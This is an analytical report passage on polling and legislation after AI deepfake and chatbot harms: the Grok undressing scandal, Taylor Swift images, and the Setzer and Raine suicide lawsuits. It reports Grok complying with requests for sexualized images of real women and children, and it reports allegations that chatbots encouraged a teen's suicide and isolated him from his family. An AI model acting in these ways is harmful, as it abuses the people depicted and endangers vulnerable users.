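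The robocall and the Swift images came so close together that polls can't separate their effects. When Data for Progress began asking voters about election deepfakes on January 31, 2024, the Swift images had also been in the news for days. Any alarm the poll found could have come from either incident or predated both. Pew Research Center's series shows no rise in general concern about AI that year.

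The images led a bipartisan group of senators to introduce the DEFIANCE Act within a week, on January 30. The bill would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them. The Senate passed it that July, but the House never voted on it.

The Take It Down Act, which did become law, began with a less famous case. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, made fake nude pictures of Berry and several of her friends. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took up the case and introduced the bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19, almost 16 months after the Swift images.

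The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the short deadline would push platforms to delete lawful pictures too. Few in Congress were persuaded, and the 409–2 vote suggests that opposition to the idea did little to delay the act. The Texas case came before the Swift images, so the images cannot have brought Cruz to the problem, though they did make it famous.

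South Korea moved much faster. In August 2024, journalists and victims exposed Telegram groups where members traded sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and female soldiers, many of them made by people the victims knew. On September 26, the National Assembly raised the maximum sentence for making such images to seven years in prison and made possessing or watching them a crime punishable by up to three years. This is still a targeted rule, but unlike the American law, it also applies to viewers.

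### What users asked Grok to do

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Anyone on X could send it requests in public posts. Users had been asking it to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. On Christmas Eve, Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and video, according to The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026). A typical request was "put her in a bikini". Others asked for transparent clothing, sexual poses, or blood and bruises. Grok often complied and posted the altered picture publicly.

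Requests to Grok surged on December 31, after Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

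That works out to about 8,300 an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a roughly similar figure from a separate count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 an hour over one day in early January. The content-analysis firm Copyleaks reported a much lower rate, one image a minute, on December 31, before most of the surge.

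The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X, estimated a higher total. It classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, which implies just over 3 million overall. Its wider definition included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing clothing. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, and the center estimated more than 23,000 overall. Each sampled image represents roughly 230 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

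Even the lowest of these totals is very large by earlier standards. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At Oh's rate, Grok made that many pictures in under seven hours, though a still picture takes much less work than a video.

X restricted Grok's image generation in stages. On January 8 it let only paying users request images from Grok's public account, but left other ways of using the tool open to everyone. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called this an insult to victims because it made money from the abuse. On January 14 X said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website continued to make sexual content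 in private. In March xAI restricted image generation there to subscribers. People were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

Whom people blame may affect what kind of law they want. Musk argued that Grok makes images only when users request them, and X said it would treat anyone who prompted illegal content as if they had uploaded it. If users are to blame, a law against making the images is enough. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, replied that undressing tools had existed before but had never been so easy to use or part of such a large platform. If Ahmed is right, punishing individual users leaves the main cause in place, which is an easy tool on a large platform. The volume of images supports his view, because the same users had made far fewer sexual deepfakes when it took more effort.

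### Why 97% opposition cannot show a shift

In early January, after the British communications regulator Ofcom had contacted X, YouGov asked Britons what AI tools should be allowed to do. The most widely reported result, covered in Landymore's *Opposition to Elon Musk's AI Stripping Clothing Off Children Is Nearly Universal*, was that 97% said AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children. In the same survey, 96% opposed allowing AI tools to generate "undressed" images of children, such as pictures in underwear, and 87% opposed allowing such images of adults.

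Landymore is wrong to take the result as a measure of how strongly people reacted to Grok. The question was about AI tools in general, and YouGov published no earlier answer to compare it with. Sexual images of children were already illegal in Britain and were taboo long before Grok, so the same question a year earlier would very probably have found something close to 97% too, leaving no room for a sizable rise. A few percent of people in any online survey also click carelessly, so 97% may be about as high as a question like this can go. The figure also counts mild disapproval the same as fury, so it can't show any change in how strongly people felt.

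The survey did repeat two older questions, and the answers had barely changed. Musk was unpopular with 73% of Britons, about the same as in September 2025, and 65% viewed X negatively, about the same as in January 2025. Both ratings were already so poor that they could not get much worse, but some decline was still possible because 13% liked Musk and 12% liked X.

### From the image to the tool to the platform

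People who agree that AI tools should not make these pictures can still disagree about what the government should do. Three British polls within a week covered possible remedies, from punishing the person who makes an image to closing the network that carries it.

On January 13, YouGov (2026) asked 5,357 adults about "making it illegal" for an AI company to "supply tools designed to create intimate images of people without their consent". The published figures are 64%, 11%, 5%, 12% and 8%. If they follow YouGov's usual order, from strong support to "don't know", 75% were in favor and 17% were against. Strong opponents (12%) outnumbered mild ones (5%), which is odd, given that only 5% had wanted to allow undressed images of adults a few days earlier. Some people may object to outlawing software on principle, and others may have misread the question and answered "oppose" because they opposed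 the tools.

The next day The Guardian's *X 'acting to comply with UK law' after outcry over sexualised images* (2026) reported a poll by the research group More in Common. In the poll, 58% believed Britain should ban X if it failed to crack down on nonconsensual AI images, and 60% wanted government ministers to leave the platform.

The best comparison comes from Ipsos' *Social media polling* (2026), because the same 1,088 people, interviewed online from January 16 to 19, judged three remedies. Ipsos first told them that people had recently been using AI tools to create such images of adults and children and sharing them on social media. The first remedy was to make it illegal for a person to "create or request non-consensual intimate images of people using AI tools". The second was to fine a social media company at least £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was larger,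 "if it allows users to share these images". The third was to ban the platform "from operating in the UK" on the same condition.

| Remedy | Poll | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies may not generate "undressed" images of adults | YouGov, early January | 87% | 5% |
| Outlaw making or requesting the images | Ipsos, January 16–19 | 77% | 6% |
| Outlaw supplying tools designed to make them | YouGov, January 13 | 75% | 17% |
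| Fine a platform that allows users to share them | Ipsos, January 16–19 | 73% | 6% |
| Ban a platform that allows users to share them | Ipsos, January 16–19 | 67% | 12% |
| Ban X if it fails to crack down | More in Common, reported January 14 | 58% | not reported |

Support falls as the proposed restrictions broaden, but some of the drops are polling artifacts. The drop from 87% to 77% mostly disappears after accounting for the 17% of Ipsos respondents who took neither side. Among people with an opinion, 95% were against the undressed images and 93% wanted to outlaw making them. The 2-point difference between outlawing images and outlawing tools is meaningless because it comes from two different polls. The reliable drop is within the Ipsos poll, where support fell 10 points and opposition doubled when the question moved from the people who make the images to the platforms that carry them.

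The loss of support was larger among people who had voted in 2024 for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, than among Labour voters. Among Reform voters, support fell from 71% for outlawing the images to 58% for banning a platform, and opposition rose from 12% to 25%. Among Labour voters, support fell from 79% to 73%, and opposition barely changed. Elite cues may have widened this gap. Before Ipsos began interviewing, Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, said on January 9 that all options were on the table. Musk replied the next day that the government wanted an excuse for censorship, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US Congress, threatened sanctions if Britain banned X, also before the interviews began. But Reform voters were also less keen on the narrowest measure, which nobody was calling censorship, so cues are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Women were also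 more likely than men to favor a platform ban, by 72% to 62%.

Even so, banning X, the widest remedy, had majority support in every group that Ipsos reported. This doesn't show that Britons were ready for sweeping restrictions on AI, because a ban would close one social network and leave every other image generator running. In Downs's account of fading attention, support for a restriction weakens when people notice what they would lose. Few Britons liked X, so banning it is a poor test of that account for the many who wouldn't miss it.

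Some of the support for banning X may also have had little to do with deepfakes. In the same weeks, YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026) asked people in five EU countries about a fine that the European Commission had imposed on X in December for breaking data privacy and transparency rules. Majorities in all five, from 60% in Poland to 78% in Spain, wanted further action if X didn't comply. Those people then chose among penalties. The ones who picked exclusion from the European market, alone or with fines, made up about 41% of all adults in Poland, 43% in Italy and 50% to 52% in Germany, Spain and France. The British figures of 58% and 67% are higher, but the countries and questions differ, and the Grok scandal was also in the news during the European interviews.

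### The United States in January and April

Unlike the British polls, two US polls asked the same list of questions at different times. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 US adults from January 8 to 10 whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do 15 things. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) repeated the list with 1,082 people from April 1 to 5. Because the January interviews took place at the height of the scandal, comparing the polls can show whether opposition faded over the next three months, as news coverage shifted to other topics, but not whether Grok had raised it.

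| AI tools should *not* be allowed to… | January | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate sexually explicit content of children | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Generate "undressed" images of children | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Generate sexually explicit content of real adults without consent | 89% | 88% | −1 |
| Give instructions for or encourage self-harm | 88% | 86% | −2 |
| Give instructions for making illegal drugs | 87% | 86% | −1 |
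| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 84% | 85% | +1 |
| Give instructions for making weapons | 81% | 76% | −5 |
| Generate "undressed" images of real adults | 80% | 76% | −4 |
| Identify private individuals in images without consent | 78% | 77% | −1 |
| Recommend how people should vote | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Generate realistic images of public figures | 63% | 59% | −4 |
| Give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 62% | 59% | −3 |
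| Give medical information short of a diagnosis | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| Give personalized legal advice | 49% | 45% | −4 |
| Advise on investments and finance | 35% | 34% | −1 |

In April each person saw a random 10 of the 15 items, so about 720 people answered each one. Opposition on the adult "undressed" item fell by 4 points, which is within the margin of error of about 5 points for a change on that item, given YouGov's weighting. The April sample was probably a little more permissive about everything, which makes it less likely that outrage was fading. Opposition fell slightly on 10 of the 15 items, and the largest fall was on instructions for weapons, which had nothing to do with Grok. On average, opposition fell by 1.3 points on the four items about sexual images and by 1.8 points on the other eleven.

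Opposition to undressing tools therefore lasted at least until April, long after the news peaked. That fits a norm people held before the scandal better than a burst of alarm, which ought to have faded faster on the items that had been in the headlines. In the table, nearly everyone objects when AI sexualizes a child, about four in five when it undresses an adult, and a smaller majority when it makes a realistic picture of a public figure. Opposition depends on how the tools are used, and only about a third of people would stop them from giving financial advice.

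### Whether views of AI in general moved

A scandal about one use of AI could still have turned people against AI in general, but the American polls can't isolate its effect. Both the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Gallup found more people seeing AI as harmful than a year before. The scandal happened between Quinnipiac's two polls, and probably between Gallup's, but so did nearly a year of other news.

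YouGov asked a similar question more often, and most of the rise in its polls came in the first half of 2025, at least six months before Musk's bikini picture. The share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. It has been roughly flat since then, at 45% in August (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), 49% during the scandal in January, and 46% in a poll that ended on April 2 (YouGov, *AI*, 2026).

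The share expecting positive effects seems to have dipped briefly during the scandal, but the polls can't show whether Grok was the cause. It fell from 32% in August to 26% in January, slightly more than the margin of error for a difference between two such polls, and returned to 31% in the spring. "Very negative" answers rose from 20% to 27%, then slipped to 24%. This pattern fits a short-lived reaction to the scandal. However, the positive share had also been 26% in June 2025, when there was no comparable scandal, and other events in the five months between the August and January polls could explain the drop.

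British surveys also show little general change in opinion. In a June 2026 survey for King's College London, 52% of UK adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48% in October 2023. That is a rise of only 4 points in 32 months, which leaves little for any single incident to explain. Concern about the broader problem of abuse did not rise. In YouGov's *End Violence Against Women Survey Results* (2026), from February 5 and 6, 73% said the government should be doing more to tackle violence against women and girls, the same share as a year before. The share could have risen well above 73%, and YouGov asked the question only three weeks after X changed its rules.

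Most Britons already wanted AI regulated before the Grok scandal. English, Posthofen and colleagues surveyed 12 countries, mostly in September and December 2025, and asked people to choose between letting AI develop freely and having "effective regulations in place, even if this slows down the development of AI". Majorities in every country where they asked the question chose regulation, which is close to supporting a slowdown. No British poll has repeated the question since, so Grok may have strengthened that view. On the same day as its question about undressing tools, YouGov (2026) asked whether Britain's rules for social media companies were too tight, too relaxed or about right. If the published figures follow the order of the question, 59% said too relaxed. There is no earlier reading to compare this with, so it could be a reaction to Grok or a long-standing complaint about social media.

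### What governments did, and what is in force

Governments disagreed mainly about whether to act against the platform. On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines on January 16. The Philippines lifted its block after five days and Malaysia on January 23, both after xAI or X had promised or made safety changes. Indonesia lifted its block on February 1. The blocks gave the three governments leverage over one company.

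Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on January 10 that the country was not considering a ban on X. Canadian politicians changed the criminal law instead. In the spring of 2026, members of parliament amended a justice bill, C-16, to cover AI-generated intimate images and "nearly nude" ones. They voted down a proposal to add humiliating pictures, such as those showing a woman covered in blood or bruises, although Grok's users had asked for such images. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken existing privacy law.

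Britain threatened X, but its legislation dealt with images and the tools for making them. Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime. On January 12, Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and ministers said they would bring into force a 2025 law against creating or requesting such images. It took effect early in 2026. The government also made the offense a "priority" one, which requires platforms to prevent the content from appearing as well as to remove it. *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, supported this decision and rejected the charge of censorship. It contrasted the case with Iran, where the authorities had shut off the internet after protests.

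The British plan to ban undressing tools may not cover Grok. Kendall told members of parliament that the ban would apply to apps with "one despicable purpose only". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and technology, replied that it was unclear whether this would include a general-purpose tool like Grok. YouGov's question was also limited to tools "designed to" create these images. The 75% who agreed may have thought they were supporting a ban on Grok, but a law with that wording might not apply to it. A rule that did cover Grok would have to regulate what general-purpose models can produce, and nobody asked the British public about that.

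French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on January 2, and the European Commission announced its own investigation later that month. Police searched X's Paris offices on February 3, and Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him in April. Irish police had opened 244 investigations by early March, around half of them about child sexual abuse material. EU legislators also considered amending the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, to prohibit undressing tools. Japan's government sent X written questions in January and raised the possibility of official guidance, but the country's AI law contains no penalties.

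In the United States, the Take It Down Act was only partly in force when the scandal began. Its criminal ban had applied since May 2025, but platforms had until May 19, 2026, to prepare for the 48-hour removal duty. The act also defines intimate images mainly by nudity and sexual acts, so it doesn't cover many of Grok's bikini pictures, and it gives victims no right to sue. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again on January 13, during the scandal and almost two years after the Swift images had prompted the first version. The bill then went back to the House, which had not passed the first version. States relied on existing laws. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, and nine days later 35 attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from producing sexual deepfakes. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over sexual images that a Grok user had made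 from their photographs, and nine days later the city of Baltimore brought a consumer-protection case.

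## Chatbots and teenage suicides

Two lawsuits by bereaved parents each describe a teenager who confided in a chatbot for months and then died by suicide. If the parents are right, nobody told the chatbots to do harm, whereas users asked Grok for the sexual images it made. That would make these cases loss-of-control incidents, though most people probably think of them as product safety failures.

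After the lawsuits, lawmakers proposed banning everyone under 18 from using companion chatbots, which companies build to act as a friend or partner. Such a law is still targeted because it protects a specific group, but it bans the product entirely for that group. This makes it a useful test of how far public support for restrictions goes.

### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, was 14 when he died in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, Garcia said that Setzer had a months-long emotional and sexual relationship with one of these characters, and that she learned of it only after his death. The suit alleged that the chatbot pushed him to kill himself.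 It also named Google because of its ties to the startup (Associated Press, 2026).

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Google said that it had not created, designed or managed the app. The judge let the case proceed against both companies and dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On January 7, 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia, before any jury had decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death. They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and did not disclose the terms. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen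 suicide* (2026).

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025 at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on August 26. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family when he talked about his mental health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

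OpenAI expressed sympathy but denied responsibility, saying in a court filing that November that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's two main points, that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that Raine had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. Even if both points are true, the parents could still win by persuading a jury that a safer product would have ended the conversations.

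In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine case among them. The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product. Several of the cases concern adults. In October 2026 lawyers expected four new suits to join the proceeding.

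Neither death became national news until the family sued, almost eight months later for Setzer and about four months later for Raine. A "before" poll is therefore one taken before the lawsuit, even if it was taken after the death.

### Polls before and after August 2025

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, commissioned the most useful poll from before the Raine suit. The polling firm Echelon Insights conducted it in May 2025 and found that 85% of registered voters were concerned about the effect of AI chatbots and companions on kids and teenagers. The figure appears in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls that the consumer group compiled to argue for regulation. The poll took place seven months after Garcia sued, so the Setzer case may already have raised concern. Because 85% of voters were already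 concerned, the Raine suit three months later could have raised the figure by at most 15 points.

The first poll after the Raine suit came from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that campaigns against preemption. It surveyed 2,000 voting-age Americans with YouGov in September 2025. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 90% supported letting families sue an AI company whose products had contributed to a child's suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis or addiction. About as many supported banning companies from deploying chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors.

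These figures are probably too high. The survey asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement, and offered no neutral answer. On each question, at most four of the 2,000 respondents gave no opinion, far fewer than took neither side when AP-NORC offered that option in a question about election fakes. The question about lawsuits was also worded as if the product had contributed to the harm, which OpenAI disputes.

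*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a larger survey that the institute ran with a different company. About 80% of respondents nationwide wanted Congress to hold AI companies liable for harm to children. That is 10 points lower than in September, but the wording and the sample both changed, so the difference doesn't mean that support fell.

| Date | Sponsor | Respondents | Result |
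|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Common Sense Media | Registered voters | 85% concerned about chatbots' effect on kids and teenagers |
| September 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | Voting-age Americans | 90% say families should have the right to sue over harm to a child |
| January 2026 (published) | Institute for Family Studies | Voters | About 80% want AI companies liable for harm to children |
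| January 2026 (published) | Institute for Family Studies | Registered voters | 63% oppose children having AI friends or companions |
| February 2026 | National Parents Union | Parents | 85% would require alerts to parents about harmful or illegal topics |
| February 2026 | National Parents Union | Parents | 84% want parental controls that limit topics |
| February 2026 | National Parents Union | Parents | 79% say minors should need a parent's permission |

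Every sponsor in the table is an advocacy group or think tank with a position on the issue, and none of the later polls repeats the May 2025 question. The later polls found large majorities for several targeted rules after the Raine suit, but they can't show that the suit created those majorities.

Support for keeping children away from companion chatbots altogether is lower than the 63% figure, which includes 23% who would allow them in exceptional cases. Only about 40% were opposed without exception. Another 30% thought AI companions were all right for children as long as they didn't replace human friends, and 7% saw them as a solution to loneliness. The question was also about approval, and someone can disapprove of AI companions for children without wanting a law against them.

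More than a year after Garcia's lawsuit and several months after the Raines', many respondents had no firm view on whether chatbots can be good friends and companions for children. Toscano and Stone found that 48% thought this was mostly or totally false, 8% thought it was mostly or totally true, 26% were unsure, and 19% were not familiar with AI companions.

In the same survey, parents picked their worries about their children's future from a list, and 39% chose the way technology is changing childhood. More chose health and wellness (51%), safety from crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%). The list had no item for chatbots, so the 39% also covers worries about phones and social media. These results give little reason to think that chatbots in particular had become a leading worry for most parents by then.

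Only the questions about social media were repeated over time. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed people in autumn 2023 and again from May 26 to June 1, 2026. Support for requiring people to verify their age before using social media sites rose from 71% to 78%, and support for requiring parental consent before a minor can create an account rose from 81% to 85%. The 2026 survey had 9,750 respondents. If the 2023 survey was of similar size, the margin of error for each change is about 2 points, so both rises are probably real.

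Few opponents seem to have changed sides, however. Opposition to age checks only fell from 11% to 10%, while the "not sure" group shrank from 18% to 12%. Opposition to parental consent stayed at 7%. Among people who took a side, support for age checks rose from 87% to 89% and support for parental consent stayed at 92%. As in Quinnipiac's polls on AI in general, most people who formed an opinion joined the existing majority. The chatbot cases may have contributed, but so may more than two years of argument about teenagers and social media.

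### California signs one bill and vetoes another

In September 2025, a few weeks after the Raine suit, California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom two bills on companion chatbots. Legislators had introduced both early that year, after Garcia's lawsuit and before Raine's death. On October 13 Newsom signed the narrower bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, and vetoed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064.

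SB 243 leaves companion chatbots available to minors but requires the companies that run them to take precautions, some of which also protect adults. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must repeat this at least every three hours to users they know to be minors, and suggest a break. They must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

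AB 1064, by contrast, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, as Tech Policy Press explained. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation. According to a news report republished by FIPA, a Canadian privacy association, the bill covered systems that simulate a humanlike relationship by retaining personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) notes that the state Senate had already narrowed the bill considerably by removing several provisions and types of application that had drawn opposition.

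Newsom supported the bill's goal in his veto message but objected to its breadth. According to Newsday (2025), he warned that the restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also argued that young people can't prepare for a future full of AI if they are barred from using it. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted the most harmful features, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses, as Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on industry lobbying.

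Much of this disagreement is about the word "capable". SB 243 regulates what a company does, and a company can show that it sent the reminders, whereas AB 1064 would have regulated what a chatbot might do. Because a language model can produce so many different replies, no amount of testing can prove that it will never produce a harmful one. Read strictly, the bill would have kept nearly every companion chatbot from minors. Its defenders could answer that the word "foreseeably" softens the test, since a company that had tested its product thoroughly could argue that a rare failure was not foreseeable. Nobody knows how a court would have read the bill, and some companies would probably have shut minors out rather than risk $25,000 per violation.

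Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant that many teenagers use for homework. A law limited to apps sold as companions might not have covered it, but a law broad enough to include ChatGPT would also affect its ordinary uses. Britain's plan to ban undressing tools ran into the same problem with Grok, another general-purpose assistant.

The governor accepted the case for protecting children but still vetoed a bill that might have kept them from using a general-purpose technology. He did so less than two months after the Raine suit, when attention was near its height. The veto doesn't show that Californians rejected the broader bill, since a majority of their legislators had voted for it.

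### The GUARD Act, company age limits and the laws of 2026

On October 28, two weeks after the veto, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would prohibit companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. It would also make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide, with fines of up to $100,000. Companies would have to verify the age of every chatbot user, including adults. Garcia and Matthew Raine had testified at a hearing Hawley held that September.

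The next day Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. The company that had faced the first lawsuit thus adopted, without a new law, much of what AB 1064 and the GUARD Act would have required. OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers but introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to minors. Character.AI's decision supports Newsom's prediction that a company under legal pressure may shut minors out rather than make the product safe for them, but it also weakens the claim that the industry couldn't operate under such a rule.

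Congress had not enacted the GUARD Act by the summer of 2026, and senators were still introducing alternatives. In June, Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set requirements for safety, privacy and parental control, according to the Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a bill to require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Both bills would regulate how chatbots treat minors without banning the chatbots entirely.

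The two chambers also disagreed about how strict to be. The House passed a package of online safety bills that several senators called "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own on chatbots and addictive design, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

States went further. In June 2026 New York's legislature gave final passage to S 9051, which bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous, but a bill also needs the governor's signature, which AB 1064 did not get. By August, legislators across the country had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for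 Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. The White House had opposed bills in Florida and Utah that would have required AI companies to publish child safety plans, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *American Voters Support State-Level AI Regulation* (2026).

Technology companies have mostly tried to shape these laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that they sought rules that would exempt some of their key products. An age limit on "companions" would have little effect on a company that sells a general-purpose assistant if the definition excludes the assistant.

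Ambrose argues that many of the bills copy measures that have already failed on social media, such as age checks and blanket bans, and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects even to some parental controls. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) criticizes a federal bill for imposing a single approach on all families. Parents seem less troubled by this, since 79% in the National Parents Union poll thought minors should need permission to use chatbots, though these parents may not want a law that overrides their decisions.

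### Why an age limit is easier to support than a ban

Downs expected support for a remedy to weaken once people notice what they would have to give up. But an age limit on chatbots takes nothing from the adults who decide the law, because it restricts only teenagers who are too young to vote. An adult who uses ChatGPT every day can vote to keep it from 15-year-olds and go on using it.

Age limits are also familiar. Most people accept them for alcohol, tobacco and gambling without wanting to ban these for adults, because they doubt that a child can judge the risks. The usual objection to protecting people from their own choices is much weaker for minors. Protecting children also appeals to voters in both parties. In the September 2025 poll, 95% of Harris voters and 88% of Trump voters supported the right to sue.

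Even so, support falls as age limits get stricter. Pew's 2026 social media survey found 85% support for parental consent and 78% for age checks, but *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* reports that nearly six in ten supported a ban. Many parents apparently want to control what their children use rather than have the government ban it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, polled more than 2,000 registered voters about chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships. In the poll, 82% agreed that people under 16 should be prohibited from using them, and 61% said offering them to users in general was unacceptable. The 21-point gap probably understates the difference in support for a ban, because people can find a product unacceptable without wanting it banned. Support for keeping adults from ordinary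 assistants would presumably be far lower, since romantic chatbots are among the least popular kinds of AI.

A proposed social media ban for children lost support in a British poll when it also restricted adults. In Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s*, about two thirds of the public supported a ban for under-16s. Support rose to 80% if the law also kept under-18s from romantic or role-play chatbots. It fell to about 50% if everyone in Britain had to upload an ID or a credit card, and to 48% if the law banned VPNs, which hide a user's location and could help children get around the rules. This suggests the GUARD Act could lose support, because its age checks would apply to every user.

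On June 15, 2026, the British government announced a plan to allow only adults to use chatbots that simulate sexual relationships. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues welcome the attention to young people's safety but argue that young people have bigger worries about AI.

Support extends to adults when the rule places a duty on AI companies. In the September 2025 poll, 90% agreed that the law should require these companies to put their users' interests first, and the question didn't mention age. It came after three questions about harm to minors, so people may still have had children in mind. But YouGov's two American surveys on acceptable uses of AI also suggest that concern extends to adults, since nearly nine in ten people objected to the item on self-harm, which didn't mention children. People seem to want chatbots to be safe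 for users of all ages, but to want only minors barred from using them.

Polls on slowing AI as a whole show no sign that support surged after the lawsuits. In a YouGov poll for AIPI from August 2023, listed by Public Citizen and taken more than a year before Garcia sued, 72% of voters preferred slowing down AI development. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that it needed to slow down. The questions differ too much to establish that support fell, but a large general backlash should have raised the later figure.

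Demand for more regulation also grew too early for the lawsuits to explain much of the increase. YouGov found in September 2024 that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points in a year. Garcia sued the following month. By the spring of 2026 the share was 75%, though the question was worded differently.

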